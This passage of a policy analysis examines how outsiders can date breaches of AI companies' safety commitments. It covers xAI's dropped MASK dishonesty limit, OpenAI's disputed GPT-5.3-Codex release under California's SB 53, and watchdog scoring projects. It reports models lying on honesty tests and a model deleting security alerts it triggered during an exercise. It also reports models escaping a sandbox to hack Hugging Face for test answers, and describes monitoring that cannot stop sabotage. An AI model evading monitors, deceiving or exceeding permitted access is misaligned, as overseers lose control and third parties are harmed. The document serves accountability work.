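The score may also have overstated the danger. xAI thought its safety training might be partly responsible for the score, because it had taught the model to answer anything that was not clearly a request for help with a prohibited activity. A model trained that way may obey an instruction to mislead. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. That seems right, since a programmer who hands over a task depends on the model's account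 of what it did.

The coding defence could not have covered Grok 4 Fast, a general model that xAI released in September. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. The second rate is above xAI's limit, and Microsoft's recommendation to enable reasoning implies that customers could run the model without it.

### Just under the line

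In November xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, and its card listed a dishonesty rate of 49%. Gallagher instead calls this figure an "honesty rate". The version that answers without first reasoning had a dishonesty rate of 46%, and Grok 4's had been 43%.

Grok 4.1 scored one point below the limit, but the figures do not show that xAI trained it until it passed. xAI said that it had trained the model to be honest and that this reduced lying, yet the model still lied more often than Grok 4. xAI could have got that result by aiming just under the limit or by paying little attention to it. The one-point margin is also smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.6 percentage points for a rate near 50% on 1,000 questions, so a similar set of questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

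The release date of Grok 4.1 is less clear than it appears from the model card. xAI gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users between 1 and 14 November, then issued the card on 17 November. A rule that applies at "deployment" should arguably have applied from 1 November.

xAI's other numerical limit was harder to check. It required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Grok 4.1 card reports that the company's filter missed 3% of such biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When testers added text designed to get past the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The framework did not say whether disguised questions counted, and the model itself might still refuse a question that the filter had missed. An outsider with all the published numbers could not tell whether xAI had met this limit.

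### How the limit disappeared

In December 2025 xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept both limits. The company said in both 2025 versions that it planned to add more thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. xAI (2026) now says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable, which it decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and an outsider cannot compare a score with that judgment.

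xAI also changed the test, using a modified version of MASK for its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) without explaining the modification. While the limit was still in force, it published no score for one of the model's two modes, in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interfered with the copies' instructions.

By July xAI was using "MASK-Rectified", which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Five days after the date on its August *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI corrected the MASK result, but the list of changes does not give the earlier figure.

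| Card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Test | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Below 50% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with and without reasoning | 47% and 63% | MASK | Below 50% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with and without reasoning | 49% and 46% | MASK | Below 50% |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% | Modified MASK | Below 50% |
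| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None |

The new grading may well be fairer, since saying something false while playing a role is not lying. But nobody can tell from these figures how much of the fall came from better models and how much from easier grading. xAI could have shown this by grading an older model under both methods.

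### Late model cards as a warning sign

A missing model card is easy to spot, but too common to show which company will break a more serious promise. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI all released important models before publishing their safety reports, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short. If a company has promised a report with each release, a late one also breaks that promise.

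xAI's record is mixed. It published no report on Grok 4 in July 2025, about six weeks before it released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, so an outsider could have taken the missing report as a warning. But xAI dated that model's card two days before the announcement, and outsiders learned of the breach from the card. Nearly a year later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on its card. By then, xAI no longer had a limit that the model could exceed.

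Comparing a company with its own past is probably more useful than comparing it with other companies. Google had issued a separate model card for the 2.5 version of Deep Think, so the lack of one for a much stronger version was a reason to ask questions. Anyone doing this should save copies of the cards, because the date printed on a card may not be the day it went online, and the company may later change the numbers.

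### The cost of a checkable promise

xAI exposed its own breach by publishing both a limit and a score above it. Had it promised only to make its models "honest", nobody could have given a date on which it broke the promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes on Deep Think, worried about "really bad incentives" if companies that publish nothing escape the criticism that falls on those that disclose risks. The same incentive applies to numerical limits, and the easiest way for a company to avoid another embarrassing comparison is to remove the number.

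That may be why xAI removed its limits, but there are other explanations. The June 2026 framework borrows much of its structure from the European Union's code of practice for AI models. xAI may also have concluded that MASK was a poor measure of catastrophic risk, as its critics had said from the start. Those would be good reasons to replace the limit with a better one, but xAI did not set a new numerical limit.

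Aiming just under a limit is acceptable if the limit is in the right place, just as driving slightly below the speed limit is. But AI companies choose the limit, run the test and decide what to do about the result themselves. The Future of Life Institute found, from evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

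Companies could make such promises harder to evade without making them much more burdensome. A duty to publish could begin on the first day members of the public can use a model, whatever the company calls the release. A company that sets a numerical limit could specify the version of the test and the modes the limit covers, and apply changes to either only to models released some months later. Because MASK is public, outsiders could also run it. These details matter more than the strictness of the number, since a model exceeded even xAI's very lax limit within eight days.

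### The four dates

| Commitment | Breach date | Disclosure date | Notice date for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: report publicly on its leading models | 25 March 2025, if the report was due at release | 25 March 2025 | 9 April 2025, when the promised card was still missing a week later |
| Google: evaluate materially stronger updates | 12 February 2026, if it had not run new tests | None confirmed; the missing results were visible on 12 February 2026 | 12 February 2026, for readers who knew the framework |
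| xAI: publish a safety framework | February 2025 under the Seoul commitments; 10 May 2025 under its own promise | The same days | The same days |
| xAI: deploy only models below 50% on MASK | 28 August 2025 | By 28 August 2025 | 28 August 2025, for anyone who compared the card with the framework |

The decision dates are mostly unknown. Only Google's staff could say when the company chose to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, and whether it tested the upgraded Deep Think before launch. xAI may have missed the May deadline without deciding to. By 26 August 2025, the date on the card that explains why Grok Code Fast 1's score did not matter, xAI had almost certainly decided to release the model despite that score. Its staff knew the result before then. By 30 June 2026 xAI had also decided to drop the limit, and anyone who had kept the December version could see that the limit was gone.

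## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: when a published promise has the force of law

In August 2025 xAI released a model that broke the company's own rule on lying, but no California law required xAI to follow the rule. On 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 made large developers answerable in court for their own safety frameworks. The first major dispute arose on 5 February, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and acknowledged the same day that its internal monitoring fell short of a standard its framework seemed to require.

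### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change;
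- publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than the day they deploy it, summarising their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule;
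- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework.

A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a company that released three models without a required safeguard might owe for one violation or for three. Some employees can report a violation under the whistleblower provisions, but customers and watchdog groups can only complain to the state.

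The law excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still violate the law.

New York and the European Union have similar rules. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any release in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. There seem to be no public reports of a fine so far.

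### The wording in dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models as High or Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A table lists the ability that qualifies a model for each rating, the risk that ability creates and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For a High rating in cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself works against its developers' intentions.

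GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI could not be sure the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

| Where OpenAI wrote it | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, High cybersecurity, risk column | A model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
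| Framework, High cybersecurity, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" |
| System card, introduction | OpenAI is treating the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards" |
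| System card, section on internal use | OpenAI's monitoring does not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks" |
| System card, note | The framework's wording "is ambiguous"; OpenAI meant that High cybersecurity capability requires these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it was asynchronous. It reviewed a model's actions only afterwards, so it could detect sabotage but not stop it.

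On a literal reading, autonomy is part of the reason for the safeguard, not a condition of it. The safeguards column already states one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so the drafters could have added autonomy there if they had wanted it to be a second. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from before the dispute, also gave large-scale internal deployment as the only condition, but qualified this with "probably".

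OpenAI can answer that a safeguard should be read together with the risk it addresses, and that this risk arises only when a model is autonomous. The entry on long-range autonomy gives this reading some support. If that entry applied regardless of autonomy, it would require a misalignment report for a model whose only dangerous skill was biology, which would be a strange rule to put under that heading. The framework also calls the entries in its safeguards column "guidelines", although most of them begin with "require".

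### The allegation and the replies

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published on 10 February, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson disputed this and was confident that the company was complying with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans, may change them, and need only follow them and be honest about them.

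Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that he found the passage unambiguous and thought the rule as written was the better policy. He reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing. Both are frequent critics of OpenAI, but the framework is public, so anyone can check their reading against it.

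OpenAI's timing is hard to defend whichever way the rule is read. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and it published its preferred interpretation in the document that announced the release. Because OpenAI reinterpreted the rule on the day it first applied to a product, outsiders had no way to tell whether the company was correcting a drafting error or making an excuse.

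### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI's reading would excuse the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown that ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. One proxy it named was Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor.

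The other results in the card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise it found a key that gave it access to the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts it had triggered, and finished the task. The US government's AI testing centre observed that it was still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of planning multi-stage attacks, and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that it rarely acted deceptively.

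Mowshowitz's best argument is that OpenAI was inconsistent. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, which it also could not rule out. The framework's definitions make this harder to defend. One way for a model to earn a High rating is to automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target, which comes close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. The other way, finding and exploiting important software flaws, need not involve much autonomy, but OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out either capability.

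In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". Because these were later models, the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it suggests that by July OpenAI's own reading required the safeguards. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of its models with tools.

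### What California did

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nothing suggests that it has since acted publicly over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Hugging Face break-in drew a much stronger response. By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He said in *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry.

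In mid-November, Bonta sued. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). Public nuisance doctrine is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on what a company promised. SB 53's role in the case, if any, is less clear. There seem to be no public reports of a penalty under the statute, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else.

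The state may also be running out of time to sue over the February release. SB 53 sets no limitations period. If California's general one-year limit on suits for statutory penalties applies, a claim over the release alone would expire on 5 February 2027. The state could argue that each day of internal use without the safeguards was a new breach, much as Canon's monthly overcharges were in *Aryeh*.

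### What a binding framework does to the dates

SB 53 makes it easier to establish what a company had promised on a given day, because the company must publish its framework. It also requires a report for each model, due on the day of deployment. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, came out on 5 March with the same High rating, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). If the critics are right about the framework and the safeguards were still missing, OpenAI was in breach on that date too.

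The statute's deployment rule would also have settled some of the arguments about Google. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. If Google published a model card 22 days late now, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the delay would be a violation with an exact date, unless Google could show that it had released the preview mainly for testing. The upgraded Deep Think appeared on 12 February 2026, after the law took effect. If it was a new or "substantially modified" model, its report was due that day. But each company's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

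SB 53 makes some of the evidence harder to lose. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but requires it to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The company must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can recover what was removed.

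The reports to the Office of Emergency Services help the state much more than the public, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but without names. State officials could therefore learn of a problem years before a donor or a journalist does.

A company can still rewrite its framework whenever it likes. OpenAI described its own as "a living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. SB 53 seems to let a company change a rule first and publish the change up to 30 days later. During that time, an outsider comparing a release with the published text could see a breach that the company would deny. OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex changed how the company would apply the framework without changing the framework itself. If that counted as a material modification,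 OpenAI had to publish a revised text by 7 March.

The law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models and to report how far they were involved, but it does not require the developer to involve any. Gallagher compares this with financial reporting, where companies do not write the accounting rules that auditors check them against.

### The case for leaving the standards open

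Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI, thinks the law's openness may be one of its strengths. Gallagher reports that he argues technical experts should take the lead because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives this argument some support. OpenAI could not write a reliable test for long-range autonomy in the ten months after it adopted the framework, even with all its data and staff. Legislators in 2025 would probably have done worse, and their test would have been harder to replace.

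Gallagher largely accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but objects to letting the companies write them. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Nobody has created such bodies for AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks.

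Open standards also give companies an incentive to promise little, as numerical limits did for xAI. Mowshowitz notes that enforcing SB 53 against OpenAI would punish it for making a good commitment and for being honest about not having met it. He also thinks the fines are too small to matter, and says he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid them. At the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives for OpenAI, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 1/730,000 of the company's value. Public embarrassment and the risk of a wider lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents, but both depend on somebody noticing the violation.

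The law could set minimum requirements without choosing the tests, so legislators would not need to understand cybersecurity. For example, it could require a company to treat a model as having a dangerous ability until the company can show otherwise, or to publish any new interpretation of its framework some weeks before relying on it.

### How long disclosure took

Most of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That exception does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it.

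KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excluded the Hugging Face break-in because it happened during an OpenAI safety test. This is open to argument, because the test was designed to provoke hacking, which is not quite the same as deceiving OpenAI. But nobody was hurt, and the state would have had to prove both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

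| Event | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | The Australian government, in September |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role about a week later |
| OpenAI determines that its Astra models may be Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | The public, on 18 August |

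The public learned quickly about the Hugging Face attack largely because the victim noticed it, stopped it and wrote about it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the breach about three months late. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A breach with minor effects would probably not have been reportable under SB 53, and any report would have gone to California authorities rather than the Australian government.

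For incidents SB 53 covers, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Time limits for filing lawsuits can also start when a person should have discovered the harm, but SB 53 contains no such wording. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore have longer to report an incident than one that monitors them well.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls", which fits the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the break-in had triggered no disclosure rule. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity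 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of an AI control company said that stricter rules might be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the request is useful because monitoring starts the 15-day clock.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct later in the year suggests that it does not always put a release first. Its framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for that level. After the Hugging Face break-in, several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached it. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the definition was open to dispute because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had reached the Critical level.

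On 18 August OpenAI announced that its Astra models might be Critical. It said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models planned for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But it said some Astra training was continuing under stricter security. It did not say whether the new controls met the Critical standard, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had to halt development or was doing more than its framework required.

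In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

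This was a costly decision, and one that a company that took its standards seriously would make. Outsiders could confirm only that October passed without the release. They could not tell what score the model needed, how far it fell short, whether other faults would have delayed it anyway, or whether OpenAI kept using it internally. Even if OpenAI published the same alignment tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether the model had improved or the standard had dropped.

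SB 53 does little to fill this gap. A company must publish a report only when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it shelves. Any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using the model internally would go to the state in confidence. The public therefore learns more about a release that may have broken a framework than about a decision to hold a model back. A company that wanted credit for its restraint could publish the tests the model failed and the pass mark, which would also let outsiders check its next release against them.

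### The four dates

The commitment was to have High-standard safeguards against misalignment when using a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company.

OpenAI had settled on its narrower reading by 5 February 2026, when it published the note, but the exact date of the decision is unknown. Its leaders and its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards, were best placed to know when the company first noticed the problem.

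If the literal reading is right, the breach probably came before the release, because the safeguard concerns internal use and OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help build the final one. The breach would have begun once that use was large-scale and OpenAI was treating the model as High, a date only its staff could establish. SB 53 would cover only the part of the breach after 1 January 2026. If OpenAI's reading is right and the model lacked long-range autonomy, there was no breach in February, and the more likely breach date is July 2026, when later models worked on their own for days.

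The disclosure date is 5 February 2026. OpenAI published both the High rating and the admission about its monitoring that day.

Anyone who compared the system card with the framework had notice on 5 February, though the relevant section was near the end of a technical document. The attorney general's office and Nolan's readers had notice by 10 February, when her article quoted the office's response. Employees who knew both the rating and the limits of the monitoring could have noticed earlier.

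## How outside projects score companies against their promises

The Midas Project made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex before any regulator spoke publicly about the model. Few people who care about AI companies' commitments will compare a system card with a safety framework line by line, so most depend on others to do it. Some outside projects score companies once, others grade them every few months, and others keep a running log of changes. A project that compares companies well may be little help in showing that one of them abandoned a commitment on a particular day.

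### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic check of a single set of promises is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. The White House had not said how to decide whether a company had kept its word, so the researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They applied every indicator to all 16 signatories, making 480 judgements. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled the evidence about itself.

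One indicator asks whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. It comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The scorers worked through it in three steps:

1. They looked for a company document that identified such a team.
2. They looked for evidence that the company gave the team adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both.
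3. They gave one point if they found all of this, and zero if they did not.

Only Google and Inflection scored the point, because both had built trust and safety assessments into their launch preparations and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence of its powers, so it scored zero. Anthropic also scored zero, although it had called accelerating safety work a key company goal.

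Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the rest. The final answers split almost evenly between yes and no, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes 75.6% less impressive than it sounds. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few disputed calls could change the order of companies with similar totals.

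The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because they list Palantir among eleven companies with no points for security but give it all three points in their detailed scores.

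The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices fit the commitments better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, matches the scores more closely than the signing date does. Six of the seven early signatories belong to it, and they average 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. Membership itself earned some companies points for sharing information, but on only two of the 30 indicators, so those points cannot account for most of the gap.

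### Whether silence should count as failure

A zero in this study means only that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, and for seven of the eight commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. Publishing details of how a company protects its model weights may also help someone steal them.

Wang and colleagues defend their choice by noting that the companies made these promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company met every indicator on the security of model weights, so companies must be able to disclose something without giving away their defences. This is a good reason to ask companies for more disclosure, but the 53% average does not show that companies kept about half of their commitments.

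The rubric also inflates companies' scores. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so the scorers gave it all four points for labelling AI-generated media. Without those indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. The scorers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under this rule, a scorer could miss a breach if the company had also published something reassuring.

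The method works better as a check on companies' own claims. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws as proof that it was keeping the relevant commitment, but it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so the scorers gave the company no point.

The study's scores cannot show when a company abandoned a commitment, because they cover only what each company had published by one day, with no earlier round for comparison. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came months after that cut-off. Even a second round might miss a change, because a company could keep earning a point for an old document after dropping the practice it described. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, for example six months after making it. This would help date an abandonment more than any refinement of the scoring, since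 anyone could see on the due date that a report was missing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year, so its grades can in principle show a company getting worse. For the July 2026 edition, the fourth, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas for the overall grade.

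| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous edition | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

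OpenAI's apparent decline amounts to hundredths of a point, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute also gives the company a C+ in one place in its written results.

The previous edition came out in December 2025. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that it graded eight companies and that few of the grades were above a C. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ in both December and July, although in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The overall grade is an average, so it can stay the same after such an event. If the reviewers had cut Anthropic's grade for its safety framework by a whole letter, its overall score would have fallen by a sixth of a point, or about 0.17. A C+ covers everything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so a score could fall that much and still be a C+. An improvement in another area could also have offset the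 drop. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since December, which makes the two grades harder to compare.

The reviewers noticed the change, and their comments are a much better guide than the grades. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Three other companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Reviewers said that OpenAI's framework let it adjust its requirements according to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

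In these findings, the institute identifies the version in which Anthropic changed its pledge but does not date the other three changes. Readers have to find those dates in the old texts. For example, Google already said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

The Index is also slow. It appeared more than four months after Anthropic announced its own change, and it could not cover xAI's decision to drop its numerical limits, which took effect 27 days after the Index's evidence cutoff.

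It is more useful for confirming that something is still missing. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a safety framework by February 2025. The institute found that neither had published one by June 2026, well over a year after the deadline. Yet reviewers gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing safety commitments, so a company could get credit for a commitment it was not keeping.

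### Advocacy and the open-weight objection

The institute is not neutral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

Two of the indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company can decline both without breaking a promise. The institute publishes the evidence it gives the reviewers, so a sceptic can check it. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement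 or a wide split.

Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said its customers decide how to adapt its models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and stopping them is very hard once the weights are public. But this does not explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul, since an open-weight developer can still publish its tests and thresholds.

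### How Watchtower records changes and alleges violations

A continuous log is better suited to dating. The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Projects that monitor texts generally work like this:

1. A program downloads a company's policy page at regular intervals and keeps every copy.
2. It compares each copy with the one before and marks the differences.
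3. A person or a language model decides whether a difference matters.

A program that checks a company's pages daily and logs changes can date an edit to within a day, even when the company announces nothing and deletes the old text. Deciding which edits matter is harder. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors 59 AI platforms, gave a "medium" rating to an update that changed the date on a privacy policy from 29 September to 11 October 2026, and a "high" rating to one that changed xAI's company name in its terms of service. A reader looking for abandoned commitments would have to work through many such alerts.

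A program that detects edits to company policies would not have found the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had not edited its framework. Someone had to compare the framework with the model's system card. The Midas Project also raises its concerns with the companies, as it did with Google over the upgraded Deep Think.

If the company still disagrees, no independent body exists to resolve the dispute before the model ships, as Gallagher notes. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has gone ten months without a ruling.

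An allegation on Watchtower therefore establishes when an outsider had reason to suspect a breach, but not whether a breach occurred. A donor or investor who reads a detailed allegation may be on inquiry notice from that day, and the limitations period may start then. Under the reasoning in *Nelson*, the diet drug case, the allegation would not put someone who never saw it on notice.

### The Seoul tracker and AI Lab Watch

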